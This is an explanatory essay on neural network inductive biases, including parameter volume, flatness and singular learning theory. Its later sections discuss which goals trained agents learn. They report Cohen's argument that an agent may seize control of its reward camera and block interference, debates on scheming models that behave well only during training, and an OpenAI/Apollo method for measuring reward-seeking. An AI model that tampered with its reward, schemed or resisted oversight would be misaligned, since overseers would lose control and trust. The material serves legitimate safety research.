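For large networks, researchers can measure only local volume. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the prior probability of the region around a trained network in which its output probabilities barely change:

1. Pick a random direction in parameter space.
2. Search along it for the distance r at which the outputs differ from the original ones by a set amount, usually an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats.
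3. Repeat for many directions and average rⁿ, where n is the number of parameters, with a correction for the Gaussian prior.

The average is hard to estimate because the longest direction dominates it. With 31 million parameters, a direction that is 1% longer than another counts about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much, and random sampling will almost certainly miss the longest ones. Scherlis and Belrose therefore use the record of squared gradients that Adam keeps to sample flat directions more often, and correct for the uneven sampling when they take the average. This raised the estimates, which suggests they improved, because the method tends to underestimate.

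Their figure for Pythia 31M, about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, comes from this method. It is the probability of landing in one region around one parameter setting, not the total volume of the function. The total must be larger, but nobody knows by how much.

Comparing local volumes between networks is more informative than looking at their absolute values. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR10. For one, they added a loss term that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network still fitted its training data but did worse on new images, and it had a smaller local volume than the other network. This agrees with the idea that overfitted networks have longer descriptions.

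However, a larger local volume does not always mean a better network. The volume of Pythia 31M fell throughout training as the model learned more. The poisoned classifier learned more slowly, so its volume was larger than the other classifier's for much of training and dropped below it only after about 30,000 steps. Comparing volumes is therefore meaningful only between networks that fit the training data about equally well.

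### Good solutions in small regions

Even among networks that fit the same data, the one with the larger region of parameter space may predict worse. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different amounts of MNIST and measured the volume around each one using the loss on a small subset. A network trained on all 60,000 images also fits any 60 of them. It reached a test accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 67.5% for a network trained on only 60 images. But the region around the more accurate network where the loss on those 60 images stayed below 0.1 had a much smaller volume.

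Training on 60 images never finds the better solution, as the volume hypothesis predicts if that solution's region is too small for training to find. Adding data shrinks nearly every region, but the regions of networks trained on less data shrink faster, so a region that was relatively small eventually becomes the largest. Ten times as much data reduced the longest distance from a trained MNIST network to the edge of its region by about a third. Wrongly labelled examples shrank the regions more than the same number of correctly labelled ones, so most small regions probably contain bad solutions.

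These results are compatible with a bias towards simple functions. With very little data, the simplest function that fits may be simpler than the true rule, as it usually was in the tanh networks that Mingard and colleagues initialized with small weights. A preference for large volumes then leads training to a function that is too simple. The preference leads to good predictions only when the data rule out every function simpler than the true rule.

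Fan and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern when they classified points on a spiral and trained networks on arithmetic modulo 97. In these experiments, networks trained on more data sometimes had larger regions. Measurements around single solutions also cannot rule out that many small regions have a large total volume. On a fixed data set, SAM and smaller batches gave both larger volumes and somewhat better accuracy, so the relationship between volume and accuracy depends on what one varies.

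A network can become simpler while its local volume, the size of the low-loss region around it, shrinks. In one run on modular arithmetic, the training loss hardly changed between 500 and 5,000 passes over the data, but test accuracy rose sharply as the network grokked the task, and its local volume steadily shrank. Fan and colleagues cite compression experiments by DeMoss and co-authors in which the estimated complexity of such networks falls as they grok.

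## How is simplicity measured where the loss surface is degenerate?

The volume of a low-loss region depends on how large a rise in loss one tolerates. If the loss curved upwards in every direction, lowering the tolerance would shrink the regions around all of a network's minima at the same rate, and their volumes would differ only because of their curvatures. Neural networks have many directions with no curvature, so the rates can differ too. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, uses these rates to measure complexity.

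### Why curvature is not the leading term

Take a minimum with d parameters and positive curvatures κ₁, …, κ_d. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an ellipsoid with half-axes √(2ε/κᵢ), so their volume is

V(ε) = constant × ε^(d/2) / √(κ₁κ₂⋯κ_d).

Specifying a point in this region therefore takes (d/2) log₂(1/ε) bits, plus the curvature term from the classical code-length argument and a constant. As ε shrinks, the first term grows while the curvature term stays fixed.

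If one of the curvatures is zero, the formula gives an infinite volume, because the quadratic approximation has failed. The true volume depends on how the loss changes in that direction, where it may stay constant or rise as a fourth power. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) compares the losses w₁² + w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴ near the origin. The volume of the region where the loss is below a tolerance ε shrinks in proportion to ε for the first loss and to ε^(1/4) for the second. Dividing ε by 10,000 therefore divides the first volume by 10,000 and the second by only 10.

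### The learning coefficient

If the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, the volume within ε of the minimum behaves like

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

as ε goes to zero. The exponent λ (not a curvature here) is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means that more volume remains at small tolerances, and so does a larger m when λ is equal.

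*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) explains how to calculate λ and m. A theorem by Hironaka guarantees local coordinates in which the excess loss is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)u₂^(2k₂)⋯, and the volume element, weighted by the prior, is proportional to u₁^(h₁)u₂^(h₂)⋯. Each coordinate that affects the loss has a ratio (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates that have this ratio at the same point.

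If the loss has positive curvature in every direction at the minimum, one can rescale the parameters so that the excess loss is r², the squared distance from the minimum. The volume element in polar coordinates is proportional to r^(d−1), so λ is d/2, half the number of parameters, and m is 1. For an excess loss of w₁²w₂⁴, the ratios are 1/2 for w₁ and 1/4 for w₂, and λ is the smaller of the two, 1/4.

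A model with a single tanh unit, f(x) = a tanh(bx), shows how λ can measure simplicity, because λ is smaller when the true function doesn't need the unit. If the true function has nonzero a and b, only specific values of both parameters minimize the loss, and λ is 1. If the true function is zero, the excess loss behaves like a²b² and λ is 1/2, because either parameter can vary freely while the other is zero.

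Watanabe's coefficient, λ, describes the whole parameter space. Lau and colleagues apply the same definition to a small ball around one minimum, which gives the local learning coefficient. Both definitions use the expected loss on new data, since the training loss would be uninformative at interpolating solutions. In the smooth networks that Cooper's theorem covers, λ computed from the training loss at such a solution would generally be half the number of training examples, whether the network had learned or memorized.

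### The toy network on the unit square

Suppose a and b in the toy network f(x) = abx both lie between 0 and 1, and the excess loss is (ab − c)². When c = 0, the settings with excess loss at most ε satisfy ab ≤ √ε, and their area is √ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). When c is between 0 and 1, they form a band around the curve ab = c, with area about 2√ε ln(1/c).

| Tolerance ε | Area for c = 0 | Area for c = 0.25 | Ratio |
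|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.056 | 0.028 | 2.0 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00102 | 0.00028 | 3.7 |

Both functions have λ = 1/2, but m = 2 when c = 0 and m = 1 when c = 0.25. The extra logarithm comes from the origin, where the two zero-loss lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross and every second derivative of the loss is zero.

These formulas describe the limit as ε approaches 0, and the constant C can outweigh m until ε is very small. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the area for slope c = 0.001 is about 0.0014, which is larger than the area for the zero function, c = 0. The zero function has the larger area only when ε falls below about 10⁻¹¹.

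Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of parameters leaves the local learning coefficient unchanged. This answers both of Dinh's arguments, since (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) each have λ = 1/2. But λ and m are also the same for every nonzero slope, so they cannot rank a slope of 0.25 against one of 0.5. They can also fail to distinguish singular points from ordinary ones. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, studies networks with polynomial activations and finds singular points where λ does not drop. At these points, λ is still half the number of parameters left after subtracting the dimension of the architecture's symmetries, and m is 1.

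### Trading fit against degeneracy

Watanabe's theory describes a Bayesian learner, which does not settle on one parameter setting. It starts with a prior over all settings and, after n examples, multiplies the prior weight of each setting w by e^(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on the examples, measured as negative log-probability. The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the total weight that remains. Averaged over data sets,

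Fₙ = nL₀ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where L₀ is the lowest expected loss that the model can reach. The λ term arises because only settings within about 1/n of the best loss keep much weight, and their volume is roughly n^(−λ).

Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, applies the formula to separate regions of parameter space. Region k has a free energy of about nLₖ + λₖ log n, and nearly all the weight goes to the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose one region has a λ of 10, and another has a λ of 50 but an expected loss that is lower by 0.01. With 1,000 examples, the first region's worse fit raises its free energy by 10 nats relative to the second's, but its smaller λ lowers it by 276, so the first region gets nearly all the weight. With 100,000 examples, the figures are 1,000 and 461, so the second region does.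 If we ignore the bounded terms, the two regions tie at about 43,000 examples. The switch is abrupt, since about 1,000 more examples move the odds from 100 to 1 in favour of the first region to 100 to 1 against it. Watanabe calls such a switch a phase transition.

The coefficient also determines how well the learner predicts. The expected loss of its averaged predictions exceeds L₀ by about λ/n, whereas the classical theory gives d/(2n) when the model contains the true distribution. A singular model can therefore predict well with many more parameters than its data would seem to justify. This advantage depends on the prior, and it disappears under Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that does not depend on the coordinates, because that prior is zero at singular points and λ is then at least d/2.

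### A code based on degeneracy

Urdshals and colleagues turn the volume law into a two-part code:

1. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture and a finite list of its distributions, chosen so that every distribution the architecture can express is within a KL divergence of ε from one on the list.
2. The sender names the distribution on the list that is closest to the best fit. The cost is −log of the share of parameter space that lies within ε of it.
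3. The sender encodes the n examples with that distribution, which costs up to about ε extra per example.
4. With ε proportional to 1/n, the extra cost in the third step stays bounded, and the volume law gives the cost of the second.

The total exceeds the length of an ideal code, one that knows the true distribution, by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

In the regular case this is (d/2) log n. The theorem assumes independent examples and a true distribution that the architecture can express exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, but argue that it is reasonable for pretraining if one treats each context-length chunk of text as one example.

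They also derive a rule for rounding weights. If a grid cell's volume may not exceed that of the low-loss region, each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. This argument is looser than the theorem, because a cell can have the same volume as the region and still not fit inside it. In the toy network with c = 0.25, the rule gives 3.3 bits per weight at ε = 10⁻⁴. A grid that coarse may have some point in the narrow low-loss band, but a given solution generally needs about 6.6 bits per weight to stay in the band when rounded to the nearest grid point.

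### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a large network, so Lau and colleagues sample parameter settings near the trained weights w*. They draw w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²),

where β sets how strongly the sampler favors low loss and γ keeps it close to w*. Their estimate of λ is nβ times the average rise in loss. The reason is that if the volume grows as ε^λ, weighting by e^(−nβε) gives an average excess loss of λ/(nβ). They set β to 1/log n, following Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, who proved that at this value the average loss has the same leading terms as the free energy. The sampler itself resembles SGD with added noise and a pull back towards w*.

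Estimates of λ were accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theorists know the true value. They are less reliable at the most degenerate points. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) compared several samplers on deep linear networks, and all of them gave more variable estimates at these points, with some underestimation. For most nonlinear networks, the estimates can't be checked because the true λ is unknown. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only an upper limit on λ for the networks it studies.

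The pull towards w* also makes the estimate depend on curvature. On a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature κ adds ½ × nβκ/(nβκ + γ) to the estimate instead of the correct ½. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for language models. With these values, an ideal sampler would give about 0.14 for the toy solution (1, 1), where the sharpness is 4, and 0.48 for (10, 0.1), where the sharpness is 200.02. The true λ is ½ at both. The difference vanishes when γ is small enough, and Lau and colleagues report an experiment that confirmed the invariance to rescaling.

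This makes their results on ResNet18 harder to interpret. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimated λ and raised test accuracy on CIFAR10. Higher learning rates and smaller batches also limit sharpness, so the experiment does not show whether degeneracy or curvature was responsible.

### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether estimated λ predicts how compressible a language model is. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. At each checkpoint they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels and recorded the fewest levels that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 nats or less. This tolerance is generous, since it lets the typical probability of the correct next token fall by about 40%.

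Checkpoints with a larger estimated λ needed more levels. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, linear fits to this relationship had an R² of at least 0.98. Replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations gave a similar but weaker pattern, which flattened out late in training for the largest model. The results from adding noise in proportion to each weight mostly agreed too, but those from adding the same amount of noise to every weight were less clear. The curves for removing attention heads were too irregular to compare.

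The linear fits are weaker evidence than they look, because estimated λ and the number of levels both mostly rise throughout training. Any other quantity that rises with training would also correlate with compressibility. Urdshals and colleagues show that plotting the number of levels against the training step gives similar curves. Comparing models with different λ at the same step and loss would be more convincing.

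The absolute values are also implausible, with estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a λ of 500 would imply about 0.00000007 bits per weight at the tolerance used. The researchers acknowledge that the estimates depend on β, and that the theoretically justified value was too small for stable results. They therefore compare checkpoints of one model under fixed settings and hope the bias changes little during training.

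### Simple for which architecture?

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objects that a small λ need not mean a simple function. Skalse considers a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

If the only training example is the input 1 with target 1, both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit it. The constant is simpler, but x⁴ leaves more parameters free to vary, because a product of five factors is zero whenever any one factor is zero. Skalse concludes that x⁴ has the lowest λ and that the model is biased toward it.

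The detail is wrong, but the conclusion survives. When the data determine the whole polynomial, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2, whether or not it is zero. By Watanabe's rule for adding independent losses, λ is then 5/2 for every polynomial. The multiplicity is 7 for f(x) = 1 and 11 for f(x) = x⁴, so the region around x⁴ is larger by a factor that grows as (log 1/ε)⁴. (With Skalse's single example, λ is 1/2 at every solution and favors none of them.)

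Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote both the Lau and Urdshals papers, replied that λ measures how hard it is to represent a distribution with a particular model, not the length of the shortest program. Murfet thought the theory comes close to explaining how a model with so many parameters can predict well at all, but not why neural networks do so on natural data. Liam Carroll, who has written expositions of the theory, called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ to correlate with Kolmogorov complexity in practice. Skalse agreed that this is probably true of neural networks, but pointed out that the theorems do not establish it. The correlation would have to follow from how an architecture maps parameters to functions.

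Comparing estimates of λ between architectures can therefore mislead. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), a network that memorized had a smaller estimated λ than a generalizing network with a different architecture.

### Finite data and SGD

The volume law describes the limit of vanishing tolerance, which corresponds to unlimited data. The loss w⁴ + 0.0001w², for example, has positive curvature at zero, so λ is 1/2. But above a loss of about 10⁻⁸ the quartic term dominates, and the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/4. Because the relevant tolerance for n examples is about 1/n, a learner would need well over 100 million examples before the true λ described its behaviour.

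Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that real networks are usually in this situation. Exact singularities are fragile, since a tiny change to the loss can remove them, and with many parameters the theory may need an enormous amount of data. One of Vaintrob's examples is factorizing a weight matrix whose singular values decline gradually, as they often do in trained networks. The theory requires some singular values to be exactly zero and the rest clearly larger, but a gradual decline has no such gap. Vaintrob still values the measurements and suggests treating them as thermodynamic quantities, like a heat capacity, that describe the loss at a chosen scale.

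ReLU networks raise a related problem because their loss is not analytic. Skalse gives the example loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero on two crossing lines, like the toy network's loss at c = 0. On a square from −1 to 1 in each direction, the share of settings whose loss is at most ε is 2ε − ε². This formula has no logarithm, so the crossing point gains no special weight.

The free-energy formula predicts where a Bayesian learner concentrates its posterior probability, not where SGD stops. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to treat the neighbourhood of a trained network as a small Bayesian model. This makes λ meaningful at the point SGD has reached, but does not predict which point it will reach. In a toy model that Chen and co-authors studied in 2023, the loss fell in stages as λ rose, both as a Bayesian learner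 received more data and as SGD took more steps. Urdshals and colleagues note that theory explains only the Bayesian case.

Skalse considers this a minor issue because SGD seems to sample functions much as a Bayesian learner would, while Murfet thinks the two differ more. But the experiments behind Skalse's view compared the total volumes of functions. Even if SGD follows those volumes closely, λ gives only the rate at which a volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases, and at realistic tolerances the constant C may matter more.

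## What do these biases imply about the goals a trained agent learns?

Two agents that behave identically in training can pursue different goals afterwards, just as two networks that agree on every training example can differ on new inputs. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes the results and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. If two goals would earn the same reward in every training episode, the biases of the architecture, the optimizer and any earlier training determine which one the agent learns.

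### When the signal and the world agree

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealized agent that has to work out what its reward depends on. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that says how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number off the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. At least two hypotheses explain all the rewards so far:

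- World-state model: reward equals the number on the box.
- Signal-based model: reward equals the number that the camera sees.

Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, they make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probability where it started:

P(world-state | rewards) / P(signal-based | rewards) = P(world-state) / P(signal-based).

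The agent could test the world-state model against the signal-based model by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, which would refute the world-state model. No experiment could refute the signal-based model, because the agent learns only about rewards that reached it. An agent that accepts the signal-based model and plans to maximize reward has a reason to take control of what the camera sees and to stop anyone from interfering.

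In the interview, Cohen sets out five assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. A very advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. The world-state model is "not going to be deemed way more plausible a priori than the proximal model".
4. Experiments that separate the two models are cheap.
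5. Gaining lasting control over the reward is possible.

The assumption about prior plausibility fails only if the agent starts out strongly favouring the world-state model over the signal-based one. Cohen thinks it does fail for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates the game. But an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers can represent the signal-based model with little added complexity.

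### How strong would the prior have to be?

How much more plausible is "way more plausible"? That depends on what the agent stands to gain from a test. Suppose it gives the world-state model odds of 2^Δ to 1, so that the signal-based model has a probability of about 2^(−Δ). If a test costs c and controlling the signal would be worth G, testing pays when

2^(−Δ) × G > c.

Cohen's example has odds of a billion to one and only five rewards left to collect, so testing is clearly pointless. With a million rewards to come, each worth at most 1, and a test that reduces total reward by 0.1, the agent should test unless Δ is above about 23 bits. The threshold rises slowly with the agent's horizon, since a thousand times as many rewards adds only ten bits.

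A designer might try to supply those bits with a button that marks certain rewards as not counting, an idea Cohen considers. The signal-based model would then have to be "what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", while the world-state model would stay as short as before. Further exceptions might lengthen the signal-based model until the agent ignored it. Cohen offers this only as something to investigate.

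His argument concerns an agent that holds explicit beliefs about reward and revises them as it acts. A trained network might instead have a fixed goal in its weights that no later experiment would change. In that case, the training procedure's prior matters rather than the agent's.

### Would a simpler goal save anything?

Most of the debate about this second kind of prior concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well during training only to protect some other long-term goal. Evan Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that a preference for simplicity favours schemers. He measures a model's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm it runs. He divides this algorithm into a model of the world, a procedure for finding good actions, and an objective. All successful models need roughly the same first two parts, so he compares the shortest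 objective that each kind of model could have.

A model whose goal is exactly what its trainers reward has to contain the full training objective. A schemer can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, because any such goal gives it a reason to behave well during training. The more complicated the training objective, the larger the schemer's advantage in simplicity. Hubinger does not know how large this advantage is in practice. He thinks that something as simple as combining several models might overcome an advantage of 10 bits, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. He adds that schemers are slower, since they have to reason from their goal to good behaviour, but he expects that a strong bias towards speed would make models worse at their tasks.

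Robert Kirk objected in a comment that a schemer, too, needs a full description of the training objective to determine what to imitate. If every kind of model stores that description in its world model, an aligned model's objective can point to it.

Joe Carlsmith quantifies this objection in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He distinguishes Hubinger's code length from "parameter simplicity", the number of parameters a network uses to encode an algorithm. He also warns against using "simpler" to mean just "more probable beforehand", which makes simple goals more likely by definition. If a model with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters. A goal that doesn't require one of these concepts therefore saves at most a millionth of the network's parameters.

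But a schemer has to understand honesty anyway, so a simpler goal would save parameters only in the pointer to the concept the model pursues. Fifty bits can give each of 2⁵⁰ concepts its own address. At one parameter per bit, the simpler goal would therefore save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

Whether 50 parameters is a small number depends on how simplicity affects which model training selects. Carlsmith distinguishes two possibilities. Spare parameters might help the model earn more reward, in which case 50 of them would make almost no difference. Or training might prefer simple models even when they earn no extra reward, which would be a form of implicit regularization. The effect would then depend on how strongly training responds to each bit, not on the size of the network.

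If "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a strong enough preference for simplicity should produce models with that goal even if every training task was about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this would happen, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the path training takes.

Simplicity can also favor reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes it as a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A schemer may have a shorter goal, but it needs that extra reasoning. Which of the two is simpler therefore depends on whether one measures the goal alone or the whole algorithm.

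### What should one count?

According to a related counting argument, many goals would lead a model to scheme and few would lead it to do what its trainers intend, so training should usually produce a schemer. Carlsmith is not convinced by the strict version, which treats every goal as equally likely, though a vaguer version influences him. He notes that even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, 100 gradient steps that each halved the possibilities would overcome the ratio. But gradient steps can do this only if the goals lead to different losses or rewards. If two goals fit all the training data equally well, only the biases of training can favor one over the other.

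Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that networks always overfit, because far more functions memorize a training set than generalize from it. They cite networks that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Nearly all the functions that fit those examples fail on the rest of the 100 million possible problems, yet the trained networks did well on new ones, so training clearly does not sample uniformly among functions.

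They would instead look at the biases networks actually have. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which they think makes long chains of scheming thoughts hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly with their inputs, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a chance to escape. These points apply less to the two reward models, since neither needs a sudden switch. Networks also still learn sharp distinctions when fitting the data requires them.

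Belrose and Pope also object to the idea that a model stores its goal in a separate slot. They argue that there is little reason to expect a network trained end to end to keep its goal separate from the machinery that pursues it, and that "goal" is mostly a label for patterns of behaviour. If so, the goal alone has no well-defined length.

Hubinger answered that he had never meant to count functions and that doing so is never sound. He counts programs, written as strings of bits. Counting programs this way gives more weight to simpler ones, because a program of K bits leaves the remaining N − K bits of an N-bit string free, so 2^(N−K) strings begin with it. The number of goals can still matter, but only after each goal is weighted by its simplicity. For example, one 20-bit goal outweighs a thousand 40-bit goals combined by about 1,000 to 1. On this view, generalization is expected, since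 simple functions get most of the weight.

The disagreement is then about which prior to use. Belrose objected that nobody can run a learner that weighs all programs by length, and that gradient descent works differently. Hubinger agreed that one should use whatever prior comes closest to deep learning. When Belrose proposed the Gaussian process that describes very wide random networks, Hubinger welcomed the idea but said that such low-level priors are hard to connect to properties like deception, and neither of them did the calculation.

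In another exchange, Hubinger wrote that essentially all his hope about the biases of neural networks rests on those biases not resembling a true simplicity prior. Belrose considered simplicity good news for alignment, but expected it to have nothing to do with Kolmogorov complexity. They mean different things by simplicity, so they disagree less about whether it is dangerous than they appear to.

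*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the problem of counting goals to Bertrand's paradox. A random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle with probability 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one randomly picks its endpoints, its distance from the centre along a radius, or its midpoint. "Most goals" is similarly undefined until someone specifies how training samples goals. One commenter suggested counting all possible settings of a network's weights. This is well defined, and is what parameter volume measures, but training does not pick weights uniformly at random.

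### A small reward model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) predicts a model's motivations from how far each motivation leads to behaviour that training selects and from the "implicit priors" of training. When two reward models lead to the same behaviour, only the priors can distinguish them. Flatness, margin, rank, parameter volume and code length are all candidates for these priors, and their predictions differ.

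Take a network that predicts reward from two inputs, an estimate z of the state of the world and a reading s of the reward signal. In training, s is always 3z and the reward equals s. The network computes a₁b₁z + a₂b₂s, so the world-state model has the products (3, 0) and the signal-based model has the products (0, 1). For a training example with z = 1 and s = 3, the measures come out as follows:

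| Measure | World-state model | Signal-based model | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest squared norm of the weights | 6 | 2 | signal-based |
| Relative parameter volume | 1 | about 9 | signal-based |
| Lowest Hessian trace | 12 | 36 | world-state |
| Adaptive sharpness | 36 | 36 | neither |

(The volumes assume a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 on each weight, and allow each input's contribution to the output to be off by 0.1.)

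A preference for large margins and small weights favours relying on the signal, because the signal is the larger input and can be used with smaller weights. As in the two-feature example, this depends only on the sizes of the inputs, not on their meaning. If pretraining had given the network a strong internal feature for the state of the world, with z three times as large as s, the same preference would favour the world-state model. The result also depends on the optimizer, since sign descent on a plain linear model would give both inputs equal weight and produce a mixture of the two reward models.

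**Flatness.** The solution that relies on the larger input is sharper, because changing the weight on a large input moves the output further. Label-noise SGD lowers the trace, so here it would drift towards the world-state model, against the preference for a small norm. Making z the larger input also reverses this result. Adaptive sharpness doesn't depend on the sizes of the inputs and is lowest, at 18, for a mixture in which both contribute equally. SAM's benefit for hard features may not come from flatness, and it would favour whichever reward model the network learns more slowly.

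**Parameter volume.** The factor of 9 corresponds to about 3 bits, and it falls to about 2 if the prior's standard deviation is 2. In a deep network, the weights that compute z from raw observations also count. If training has to build a world model from scratch, few parameter settings will produce one, and the signal-based model gains a much larger advantage. But the signal may be harder to compute than z. Language models do not usually see their reward while they work on a task, so a model that follows the signal has to infer what a grader would approve of. After pretraining, the relevant volume is that of changes to the pretrained weights.

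Each reward model uses only one product, so a preference for low rank doesn't distinguish between them unless the network must also predict something else. Suppose it must also output the state of the world, including on pretraining inputs that have no reward signal, and the inputs are rescaled so that z and s are equal in training. The weights for the state must then be (1, 0), while those for reward can be (1 − t, t) for any t. The matrix with these two rows has determinant t, so its rank is one only at t = 0, which is the world-state model. The nuclear norm is also smallest there, at about 1.41, compared with 2 for the signal-based model. A preference for low rank thus favours the reward model that reuses what the network already computes for another purpose. If the other task were to output the signal, low rank would favour the signal-based model instead, and if the network had to output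 both, the rank would be two for every t.

Code length hardly depends on the sizes of the inputs. If the agent receives its reward as a number, "predict the number in this channel" is a very short program, while a program that works out the state of the world from camera images is long. Chess is the opposite case, because the game has a short description and the hardware that scores it has a long one. A pretrained model may already have concepts for both the task and the grader. The two goals then differ only in the length of the pointers to those concepts, perhaps by a few dozen bits, and either pointer could be shorter. Changing the programming language can also shift code lengths by a constant, and Carlsmith is unsure when such constants matter. If the constant is a few hundred bits, the choice of language could reverse a difference of 50 bits.

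### From bits to odds

It is tempting to convert such differences into probabilities. Suppose that training picks among the networks that fit the data in proportion to parameter volume, and let V_W and V_S be the volumes of the networks with the world-state and the signal-based goal. The odds are then V_W/V_S. If these volumes also fall with description length K as 2^(−K), and the world-state goal is shorter by Δ bits,

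V_W/V_S = 2^(−K_W) / 2^(−K_S) = 2^Δ.

A difference of 50 bits would mean odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. Carlsmith's 50 parameters would therefore be enough to determine which goal the agent learns, even though they are a negligible share of the network.

Both steps can fail. Code length sets only an upper limit on volume, so volumes might fall only as 2^(−K/2), which would reduce the odds to about 34 million to 1. The evidence that training samples solutions in proportion to their volume is mixed, even for small networks. No experiment has tested whether reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model samples goals this way.

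If training instead tends toward solutions with a small norm, we can't convert a goal's description length in bits into the odds that an agent learns it, because the outcome depends on the sizes of the inputs rather than on program length.

Evidence from the data is also measured in bits, and it can easily outweigh a prior. The signal and the world agree perfectly only if the grader never makes a mistake. Suppose it misjudges 1% of attempts and the network can predict which ones. The signal-based model then explains every reward, but the world-state model has to treat the mistakes as noise, which takes about 0.08 extra bits per example to encode. The difference is enough to outweigh a 50-bit prior advantage after about 620 examples, and it reaches about 800 bits after 10,000. If the network can predict the signal accurately, enough data will therefore favor the signal-based model, even if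 the world-state model is simpler.

### From CoinRun to language models

The best-known experiment on goals that coincide in training used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and co-authors trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge. The agents learned to run to the right, and did not go and collect the coin when it was elsewhere. As a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out, placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. Agents trained this way could have learned "go right, with some exceptions", but they learned to seek the coin.

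That remedy worked because the reward followed the coin. It cannot separate the world-state model from the signal-based one, because the reward follows the signal whenever the signal and the world state differ in training.

To find out which one a model follows, researchers have to change what it believes about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this in a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards change its behaviour. Their procedure has three steps:

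1. Generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one option and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority is the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they choose each option.

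The documents describe only what the authorities want, never how AI models behave, so they give the model no behavior to imitate. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but models tend to recognize such prompts as tests. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.

Højmark and colleagues also had to set two authorities against each other. In early trials with one authority at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted it. To validate the final method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version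 had been trained to please.

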